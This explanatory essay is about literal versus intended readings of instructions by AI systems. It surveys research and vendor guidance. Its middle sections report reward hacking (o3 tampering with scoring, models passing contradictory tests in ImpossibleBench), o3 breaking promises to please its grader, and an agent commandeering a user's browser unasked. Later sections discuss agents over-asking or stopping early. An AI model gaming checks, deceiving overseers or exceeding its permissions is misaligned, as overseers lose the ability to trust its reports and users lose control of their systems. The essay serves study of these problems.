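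Here w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour Alice's score produced in testing, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing scores. P(w) is the robot's prior belief about the weights. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the scores Alice could have written, which stops the robot from favouring weights that make every behaviour look good.

The test map has no lava, so the lava term in w·φ̃ is zero whatever the lava weight is. The same holds for every other score that Alice could have written, so Z(w) does not depend on the lava weight either. Alice's score therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before. A literal robot would instead act on whatever lava weight the score happened to imply.

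A robot that is unsure what lava is worth can still drive through it. Suppose the direct route takes four steps, one of them across lava, while a detour takes ten, and each step loses one point. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth +5, 0 or −20, the direct route scores +1, −4 or −24. The average is −9, which is better than the detour's −10, so a robot that maximises its average score drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the weights it treated as plausible. The direct route then scores −24, so the robot takes the detour.

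In simulations on small grid maps, this robot reliably avoided the lava when it could recognize each terrain directly. It also did better than a literal robot when it had no built-in way to detect lava and had to work from raw measurements. Both robots did worse when Alice's score relied on software that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot did worse because it was harder to infer Alice's wishes from behaviour planned on terrain the software had already sorted.

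Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatic inference, with the designer as the speaker. Like the listener in the old-reports example, the method needs someone to supply the list of possible meanings, and it fails if nothing close to the true goal is on that list. It can also make a robot too cautious, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. And the experiments used a simulated Alice, so they didn't test how well the assumption about designers fits the mistakes real designers make.

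With this method, Alice no longer needs to foresee lava, but she does need to make sure that the robot knows which conditions she tested. It is much more reasonable to hold her responsible for that.

### Would a cleverer system still be literal?

Alice's robot has no information about what lava does to robots. A system with expert knowledge of the world would have that information, but writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it would still follow a bad instruction literally.

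In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI could do what people ask in a destructive way they had not foreseen, which he called "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, explains that this happens when such a way turns out to be the easiest. For example, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. According to a discussion of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), human programmers would think of jokes because natural biases and filters keep the other methods from occurring to them, but an AI may have no such filters.

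Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, replied that a machine like this would be incoherent. In the title's scenario, an AI built to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. The AI has to be intelligent enough that nobody can stop it, yet believe that benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will. Loosemore argues that the scenario tacitly assumes a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI acts on whatever its reasoning concludes and never considers that the reasoning might have gone wrong. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it should suspect a mistake when its programmers protest. Loosemore expects that a machine with such a contradiction in its design would notice it and rebuild itself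 to take more context into account.

He also thinks the scenarios assume the wrong kind of machine, one that reasons in formal logic from explicitly stated goals. He expects human-level AI to work more like a brain, with many small elements that settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. In such a system, no single badly worded goal could control the machine's behaviour.

The writer Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013. When a powerful AI grants a wish badly, people assume that it misunderstood, that it was too weak or that it was malicious. Bensinger pointed out that it may instead understand the wish perfectly and not care. The AI's understanding of the wish is part of its picture of the world, which is separate from the goal its builders gave it, so improving its understanding does not correct the goal. Telling it to "do what we mean"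 doesn't solve the problem, because programmers have to write that goal into an early version that cannot yet understand what they mean, and they cannot ask the later, cleverer version how to write it.

The disagreement is over whether a goal is a kind of belief. If a system's goal is to do whatever its designers want, it has to form beliefs about what that is, and a protest from the designers is strong evidence that it has got something wrong. Loosemore's argument works for that system, and inverse reward design is an attempt to build one. The argument doesn't work for the cataloguing agent, whose goal is to produce as many entries as possible. The agent correctly concludes that pasting one description everywhere achieves this, so the museum's objection doesn't reveal an error in its reasoning or a contradiction for it to repair.

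Bensinger's reasoning is therefore stronger, but it shows only that such a system is possible. It also assumes that programmers write the goal directly, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from further training. These models usually do what people mean, which fits Loosemore's expectation that systems sensitive to many weak constraints would handle context well. Some critics conclude that the old fear was mistaken, while its defenders answer that they worried about what an AI would care about, not what it would understand.

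A model that aims to do what the user intended behaves identically to one that aims for a high score whenever the score rewards what the user intended. Everyday helpfulness therefore cannot show which aim a model has, and the evidence has to come from situations where the two aims conflict.

### Models that can say what the user wanted

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports some of these situations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested them on software development and AI research. In some runs, OpenAI's o3 model got a high score by interfering with the scoring or obtaining the answers instead of doing the task. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which had no notion of what a race was, o3 could answer questions about the user's intention. When METR asked whether one such plan adhered to that intention, o3 answered "no" in ten out of ten attempts.

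METR found that o3 did this in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. The tasks in the second set let the model see the whole scoring function, which may have prompted the model to try gaming it and made doing so easier. Those tasks may also have been harder. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knows of only one human tester who did anything similar, even though the testers had a financial incentive to score well.

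METR asked its question after o3 had made its plan. The car-wash studies found that models can state a fact when asked and still fail to use it, so the ten answers prove only that o3 could recognize the conflict once someone pointed to it. METR also arranged for OpenAI to search o3's private reasoning in 2,752 past queries, and the flagged passages that METR read matched the strategies o3 had described in its output. This match makes it unlikely that o3 used the strategies by accident, but it doesn't prove that o3 recognized them as unwanted while planning them. On some other tasks, o3's output consistently described its actions as what the user intended. METR acknowledges that a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

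In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed some of this doubt by putting the intent in writing. They took programming tasks that come with a written description and automated tests, and altered the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the description implies that the answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. They told the model to prioritise the description and, if the tests were flawed, to stop and explain why. No program that follows the description can pass the altered tests, so every pass counts as a violation and the ideal score is zero.

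On tasks based on real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers had changed a single expected result and 54% when they had added tests that contradicted the existing ones. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles with one changed result. More capable models generally passed more often, but the newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A model cannot have been unaware of an instruction it was given, but it may have misread the situation. Claude Opus 4.1 followed one faulty test and said this kept the software compatible with older versions. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A human programmer might also wonder whether the description was out of date, but the instructions covered that case too by telling the model to stop.

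Wording had far more effect here than in METR's tests. On puzzles with contradictory tests, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the software repairs, a stricter prompt only cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a human then cut the rate to 9%. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

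In its added instructions, METR told o3 what not to do, whereas Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini also gave the model an acceptable way to finish without passing. That may explain why their wording worked better, although the tasks also differed. If so, whoever sets a task that can only be finished with a passing score is partly responsible when the model cheats, as people also do when pressed to meet an impossible quota.

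### Siding with the grader

A model might break a written instruction to get a high score, or out of a learned habit of making tests pass. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to separate these explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during training.

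They first make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain programming style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI models behave, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

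gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The preferences have to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it. The researchers train the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might think a stated preference is a test and respond accordingly.

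They applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap widened from 16 percentage points to 78.

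The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted finished tasks did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour, while learning that the leadership wanted honesty had hardly any effect.

Unlike the other two, this design changes what the model believes and measures what happens, so it gives the best evidence of the three that a model's choices can depend on what the grader wants when the developer wants the opposite. It is weaker evidence that the model has the developer's wishes in mind when it chooses. In one published example, the late version recalls that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, considers how the task will be graded, and breaks the promise. In another, it recalls only the grader's preference. Some of the gap may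 therefore come from the model forgetting what the developer wanted rather than overriding it.

The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested did not include the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed a model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. This error matters less when comparing early and late o3, since a constant bias towards the grader would affect both.

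Højmark and colleagues also examined two models from another organisation, Redwood Research, whose training on programming tasks had taught them to cheat the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on a question of programming style was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without that training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the models' particular tricks, which suggests that the models had learned to please graders in general.

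More capable models still have this problem. The paper cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. These findings support Bensinger's distinction between understanding a wish and acting on it, but not his picture of an AI fixed on a goal that its programmers wrote. Nobody programmed o3 to please the grader; that tendency developed during training, and giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back removed most of the gaming.

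The developer decides how a model is graded, and the operator who types a request has no say in it. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming a task also rewards gaming that the monitor misses. It considers fixing the scoring function each time safer, though harder.

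## How developers decide how literal a model is

What developers reward in training also affects how literally a model follows instructions. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. If someone types "List three causes of the First World War", it may produce more exam questions instead of following the instruction, because sentences like that often appear in exam papers. Developers turn the model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it further on instructions paired with good responses.

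Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential version of the method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Hired raters wrote good answers to sample instructions, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The raters then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same instruction. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

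Raters' preferences determine how literal the assistant becomes. Suppose someone asks for a two-line summary of a contract that contains an alarming clause. If raters prefer a longer answer that warns about the clause, the model learns to go beyond the request. If they mark that answer down for breaking the two-line limit, it learns to keep to the limit. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer what the user intended, including things such as truthfulness that users rarely ask for. If the raters had instead used a checklist of the instruction's explicit demands, the model would have been more literal.

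### Tests that a program can mark

Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters disagree, so developers also use tests that a program can mark. The best known is IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each of its roughly 500 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more rules of 25 kinds, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas or mentioning a keyword three times. The program checks only the rules, so an excellent 390-word answer fails where one padded to 400 words passes. The prompts rarely give a reason for the rules, so working out a rule's purpose does little to improve a model's score.

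The researchers found their own checker too literal. If a model introduces a letter with "Sure, here is your letter", the program may fail the answer on a rule about how the letter begins. The researchers therefore added a looser score, which also passes an answer if it meets the rules after the program removes its first line, last line or formatting marks.

Researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI published a harder test, IFBench, in 2025. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of rule instead of a general skill, and most models did much worse on IFBench's 58 new kinds. The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for passing the checker. Scores rose, but the trained models tended to put the rules ahead of the rest of the request, much as the museum's cataloguing agent pursued its count of entries. Adding a reward for general quality helped reduce this problem.

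A high score on one wording of a request is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tested 46 models on IFEval prompts and on close variants that reworded the request, added distracting material or slightly changed the task or its rules. Performance fell by as much as 61.8% when a model had to succeed on every variant in a group to get credit. Such a fall is partly due to the scoring rule, because a model with an independent 95% chance on each of ten variants would pass all ten only 60% of the time. Still, a person who uses a system daily will phrase requests in many ways and needs most of them to work.

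Outsiders cannot easily tell how much tests like these count when Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model. The tests make it easy to reward a model for following the exact wording of an instruction, but rewarding it for doing what the person meant still requires a judge who can work out what that was.

### From Claude 4 to Fable 5.2

Both companies publish guides for customers on how a new model differs from the last one. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the Claude 4 models of 2025 to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models might now have to request it. When a customer typed "Create an analytics dashboard", earlier models had supplied extra features without being asked. Anthropic now advised customers to add a request for as many relevant features as possible.

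When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that the model "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so old prompts could produce unexpected results. The new model reduced skipping, which was a defect, but also loose interpretation, which had sometimes made up for a badly worded instruction. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) adds that the model handles ambiguity better than its predecessor. A literal model can still do this by following what the instructions say and making sensible choices about what they leave open.

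According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the model interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". The company told customers to describe the result they wanted rather than the steps to reach it, and to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, written for a model released in May 2026, gives the most exact description of a literal model. The model does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made. An operator who wants the same formatting throughout a document has to say that it applies to every section. The model is more literal at low "effort", a setting that controls how much it thinks and how many words it processes. A deployer who lowers the setting to save money may therefore get a more literal model.

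Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, drew the opposite complaint. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making defensive backups of code. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking the model, soon after its release, to look at an application's dependencies, the outside software it relies on, to help find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. When he came back to his computer, the model was opening browser windows, first in Firefox and then in Safari. He hadn't told it to use a browser and had doubted that it could.

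Reproducing a fault is a sensible way to find its cause, so the model probably understood Willison's goal correctly. But it also inferred that it had permission to take over his browser, which nothing in his words supported. Anthropic's suggested remedy for Fable 5 is a standing instruction that when a user describes a problem or asks a question, the model should report what it finds and stop.

Later guides describe both kinds of error, sometimes in the same model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists as symptoms both unrequested fixes and requests for permission to do work the user has already ordered. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and it supplies text telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that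 the model, released in November 2026, sometimes stops before finishing the work, more often at low and medium effort. Its coding agents may also point out nearby problems without fixing them.

These descriptions can't be used to rank models from different companies by literalness. Each company compares a model mainly with its own earlier ones, and none of the guides measures literalness in a way that would let a reader compare GPT-6.2 with Fable 5.2. The descriptions do show that models don't always become less literal as they become more capable, since Opus 4.7 was both more capable and more literal than Opus 4.6.

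Deployers can also make the same model much more or less literal. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that if an operator types "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the operator wanted them made. It offers two paragraphs that deployers can add to the system prompt, the instructions they place before every conversation. One tells the model to infer the most useful action and proceed, while the other tells it not to change anything until somebody clearly asks.

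A small hint in the prompt can also change how literally a model follows instructions. Xataka's *Anthropic ha descubierto lo que mi madre ya sabía* reports a test in which Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 small programming tasks. When the prompt said that the code belonged to the model, it merged repeated code in about half of its attempts, compared with fewer than one in ten otherwise. The sentence about ownership contained no request to tidy the code, but the model behaved as though an owner would want it tidied. Anthropic recommends leaving the sentence out when a customer wants as few changes as possible.

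### One code review, two readings

Suppose a software team tells a model to review each change to its billing program and "only report high-severity issues". A literal model reports only the bugs it judges to be high-severity, while a liberal one reports the bugs it infers a billing team would want to know about.

| What the model finds | Literal model | Liberal model | What the team wants |
|---|---|---|---|
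| Anyone can log in with an empty password | Reports it | Reports it | A report |
| Some invoices come out one cent too low | Leaves it out as minor | Reports it because customers' money is involved | A report |
| A variable has a misleading name | Leaves it out | Reports it as a likely source of future bugs | No report |
| A nearby function is clumsy but works | Leaves it alone | Rewrites it | No change |

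The liberal model's mistakes are easy to see, because the team gets a comment it did not want and a rewrite it has to check. After enough of these, the team may stop reading the reports. The literal model's mistake is harder to notice, since a report that omits the invoice bug looks the same as a report on a program without that bug.

Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.8 warns customers that the model, when told to report only serious issues, may investigate as thoroughly as before but withhold bugs it considers less serious. Its measured performance can therefore fall even though its ability has improved. Suppose a program has 20 real bugs. An older model finds 12 and reports them all, along with eight false alarms. A newer one finds 16 but judges only nine to be serious, and reports those along with one false alarm. Recall, the share of real bugs reported, falls from 60% to 45%, while precision,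 the share of reports that are correct, rises from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every finding, with estimates of severity and confidence, and filtering the list afterwards. If the customer wants the model to do the filtering, they should replace "important" in the instruction with a concrete test that the invoice bug would meet, such as whether a bug could cause incorrect behaviour or a misleading result.

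Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but a trial by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, adds little support for it. Flores and Vijay (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on 100 proposed code changes and compared it with the mix of models the company normally used. Critical findings fell from 35 to 29, which they tentatively attributed to the model's literal reading of cautious prompts. But minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, whereas a model that withholds small problems should report fewer of them. Major findings fell from 119 to 81, so the model may have rated similar bugs as less severe. The drop of six critical findings could also be due to chance, and because the comparison was with a mix of models, it cannot isolate the effect of literalness.

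### Letter and spirit in the companies' own rules

Both companies also publish documents on how their models should interpret instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Near the start, it gives an example of what can go wrong, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

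OpenAI puts the desktop example under "misaligned goals", as a misunderstanding of the task, not under its separate category for harm that a model causes by simply following instructions. Like the archivist's "make some room in this folder", the request could be carried out in several ways, and OpenAI treats choosing the wrong one as the assistant's error. A user who is told that the assistant "only did what you said" could cite OpenAI's document in reply.

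Besides having the model fill gaps in instructions, the Spec sets aside an instruction if the model suspects it is a mistake, for example because the user seems to have forgotten a "not". In another example, a user explicitly asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the list first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Starting the bulk deletion straight away counts as a violation.

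The Spec is much stricter about what a model may do on its own initiative. A model can suggest ways to approach a colleague after a quarrel, but it must never message the colleague itself to settle the matter. Once the user and the assistant have agreed on a task's scope, the assistant must stay within it, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI thus wants models to interpret people's intentions generously but their permissions narrowly. Under that rule, the archivist's agent should infer that the original scans matter, but it should not empty the folder next door, even if that folder looks full of rubbish. Using Willison's browser would also break the rule, unless the product had already made clear that the agent might do so.

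Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, draws a similar distinction with fewer rules. It asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. Its list of good professional habits includes staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorized to do. Claude should generally follow a deployer's instructions even if they seem odd or restrictive, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them.

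The constitution also explains why Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Anthropic also argues that a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that doesn't help the person, might learn the broader lesson that it should protect itself first. If so, training a model to obey a rule even when this defeats the rule's obvious purpose could affect the model's behaviour well beyond that rule.

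Three months after publishing its constitution, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and told customers that it took instructions literally. The constitution describes an aim that a particular model may not achieve. OpenAI likewise states in its Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Release notes are therefore a better guide for deployers to how a model will behave, while the published principles are more useful for judging whether the developer has fallen short.

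### Predictability or good guesses

Anthropic argues that literal models are more precise and suit carefully tuned prompts and automated processes that need predictable output. An accounting program that expects only a number from the model may crash if the model adds a helpful sentence about a suspicious invoice. A literal reading also leaves people in control. An operator who says "leave the spelling as it is" may be transcribing a historical letter, and a model that corrects the spelling because most people would want it corrected is following the average person's wishes instead of the operator's. When something goes wrong, the operator can compare what a literal model did with the instruction it was given. If the model guessed at what the operator meant, the reasons for its guess are harder to recover.

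That predictability is less useful to people who don't know which of their words will matter. The ACL paper found that small changes in a prompt could turn success into failure, and the archivist who typed "every file with 'draft' in its name" did not foresee losing the draft-horse files. Literal models are predictable mainly to people who test and correct a prompt before anything important depends on it.

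The case for inference is strongest where several people give instructions at once. A coding agent may receive a system prompt from its developer, a file of house rules from the deployer and a request from the operator. Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", which no literal reading can satisfy together.

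Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company changed Claude Code's system prompt. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. That rule was wrong for very complex code and for users with other preferences. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

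The result supports letting a model infer what users want on matters such as code comments, where a wrong guess does little harm. It is weaker evidence about dangerous actions, because an average score on coding tasks could stay the same while a rare disaster became slightly more common. Anthropic says it originally gave strong guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files.

Operators can reduce how much a model has to guess by giving reasons for their instructions. In its general guide, Anthropic contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. A model that knows the reason can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce, without the operator having to list them. Anthropic similarly suggests that people using Fable 5 state what larger task they are working on, who it is for and what the result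 should make possible. These explanations put part of the intent into the instruction, so even a literal model can use it.

A company that runs one tested prompt a million times has good reason to want a literal model, while someone typing a hurried request has as much reason to want one that guesses well. Developers sell the same model to both, and any single default will suit one of them badly. That is an argument for making literalness an explicit setting instead of something customers learn about from a guide. The choice also depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be, which affects when a model should stop and ask.

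### Who pays when the default changes

In the Rational Speech Acts model, a speaker chooses words with a particular listener in mind, and people who write prompts do the same. For example, a team whose older model was too talkative might have exaggerated and written "only report high-severity issues" because the model followed such instructions only partly, and so produced about the right number of reports. If a new model follows the same prompt literally, it will report fewer issues than the team wanted.

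Many old prompts contain exaggerated instructions, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool." Anthropic advises customers to replace this with ordinary language for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because those models may otherwise use the tool too often. Instructions to double-check everything helped earlier models but make Opus 5 do needless checks. Anthropic also says that detailed guidance written for older models is often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work.

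Anthropic has to make such changes in its own products too. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the company's system prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1. The older prompt prohibited bullet points in reports or explanations unless somebody asked for them. The newer one allows them whenever the content is complicated enough to need them. A likely reason, given in the general guide, is that Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than its predecessors, so a strict rule against it can remove structure that the reader needs.

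Anthropic knew what it had changed and could adjust its own prompt before release, but its customers had to find out for themselves. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic told them to re-tune their prompts and harnesses, and OpenAI told customers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models and start with a fresh prompt. The developer writes such a notice once, but every deployer has to rerun its own tests. Those include tests for behaviour that its prompt never mentioned, which Yang and colleagues found is the most likely to get worse when a model changes. This extra work isn't inevitable, since Anthropic told customers that prompts for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 unchanged.

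A deployer can often postpone the work by staying with the old model until the developer retires it. Ordinary users have less choice. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises them to reread their saved instructions, including those for scheduled tasks, because the model may now follow "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts" more precisely. Someone who set up a weekly summary months ago may never see that advice. People who use the model through another company's product may not even know that it has changed.

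The developer is the only party that knows about a change in advance, so it should be responsible for measuring and announcing it. A deployer that has read the announcement and switches models without testing its prompts takes on much of the responsibility for what follows. It is hard to call an operator careless when its saved instruction worked for months and then began to mean something else. Anthropic has taken a little of the burden off users by adding a Claude Code command that helps them trim outdated instructions. However, Anthropic offers the command as a way to simplify instructions, and the new model can still take a short instruction too literally.

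## When a system should ask before acting

An agent that is unsure what the operator meant can ask. When the archivist typed "make some room in this folder", the agent could have asked whether that included the original scans. Answering would have taken the archivist a few seconds and saved the scans. But an agent that asked about every file would be no help, so it needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

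### Weighing a question against a wrong guess

An agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one, and c the cost of asking. If the answer always leads to the right result, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c/L.

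Suppose a question takes one minute of the archivist's time. If deleted scans go to a recycle bin and take ten minutes to restore, the agent should ask only when it is less than 90% sure. If deletion is permanent and rescanning would take two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes, it should ask unless it is about 99.98% sure. The instruction is equally vague in both cases, but a wrong guess wastes far more time when deletion is permanent. The agent can also reduce L, the time lost to a wrong deletion, by moving the scans to a holding folder instead, and then it may not need to ask.

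The rule assumes that the person knows the answer and that the agent will understand it. If the probability of a right result after asking is q instead of 1, the condition becomes (q − p) × L > c. A question that the person cannot answer leaves q equal to p, so it is not worth asking however large L is. The rule also depends on the agent's estimate of p, so an agent that overestimates p can apply the rule correctly and still fail to ask when it should.

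### Pia and Lisa

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game called Build What I Mean. A model follows a speaker's written instructions to place coloured blocks on a grid. A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per structure, for a 5-point penalty.

A model that asks and then builds correctly gets 10 − 5 = 5 points. A model that guesses, with probability p of being right, gets 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, which equals 5 when p is 0.75. Asking therefore scores higher on average when the chance of guessing right is below 75%.

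Some instructions leave out the colour or number of blocks. A speaker might describe a stack of three blue blocks and then ask for "two blocks" to the left of it, and most people would assume those are blue too. One speaker, Pia, leaves a detail out only when the usual assumption is correct. The other, Lisa, leaves details out just as often, but the assumption is correct in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

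With Pia, making the usual assumption earns 10 points each time, 5 more than asking. With Lisa, it earns an average of (4 × 10 − 8 × 10) ÷ 12, or about −3.3 points, while asking earns 5. Even a builder who knew the right alternative for the other eight cases, but not which cases they were, would be right at most 67% of the time. The best policy is therefore to ask Lisa about every gap and never ask Pia.

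A builder has to learn this during the game, from feedback that shows the intended structure after each attempt, but it shouldn't take long. After s successes in n tries, a common estimate of the chance that the next try will succeed is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If Pia leaves two gaps and both turn out as expected, the estimate is 75%, so a builder who started with no opinion of her would have reason to ask roughly two questions rather than twelve.

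In the first of two experiments, models could not ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. Each model played 30 sessions, with 20 instructions from each speaker, eight of them complete. On complete instructions, all three models were over 95% accurate and almost fully confident with both speakers. On incomplete ones, they were less confident with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also abandoned the usual assumption more often with Lisa. At least these two models, then, still relied on what Lisa said but were more cautious about filling in what she left out.

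The second experiment replaced the ratings with questions. The last column below follows from the payoffs and the models' average results.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| A perfect builder that asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

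GPT-5.1 asked only one question across all its sessions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, no matter who had left it, and Claude asked Lisa only slightly more than Pia. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but finished with fewer points, because its questions to Pia lost it about 59 points a session and it could have assumed the answers. The averages and the total of 168 questions imply a sample of only four sessions per model.

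People did adjust their questions to the speaker's reliability. In an earlier version of the game, half of the sample (40 participants) asked at least one question. They asked about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. Participants faced no penalty for asking and received no answers, so the result doesn't show that they would have weighed the benefits of asking against its drawbacks well.

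### Why doubt did not lead to the right questions

The confidence ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, and the mismatch may have a different explanation for each model. GPT-5.1's average rating for Lisa's incomplete instructions was about 2.75 out of 4, which could still mean "fairly sure". Its confidence had fallen, as it should, but perhaps not far enough to justify paying for a question. Price clearly affected how often the models asked, because in a pilot where questions were free, they asked about almost every gap.

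Gemini and Claude seem to have treated any missing detail as a reason to ask, possibly because they misjudged how the two speakers differed. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, the models said Lisa left out more information, although both left out the same amount. If a model takes Lisa's fault to be omitting more details, it has no reason to treat one of her omissions differently from one of Pia's. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the results.

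A deployer should not assume that a model that reports low confidence will also stop and ask. The harness might have to make it ask, for example by requiring a question whenever the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold set for that action.

### Stopping partway through a task

In the block game, the gap is visible in the instruction, but an agent with tools may find a reason to stop only after it has started work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with tools such as email and travel booking. One task in each pair is sound, and the other contains a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing recipient, two contradictory requirements or a broken tool.

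An agent passes the flawed task only if it explicitly asks or refuses before taking the action in question. It gets credit for a pair only if it also carries out the sound task. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

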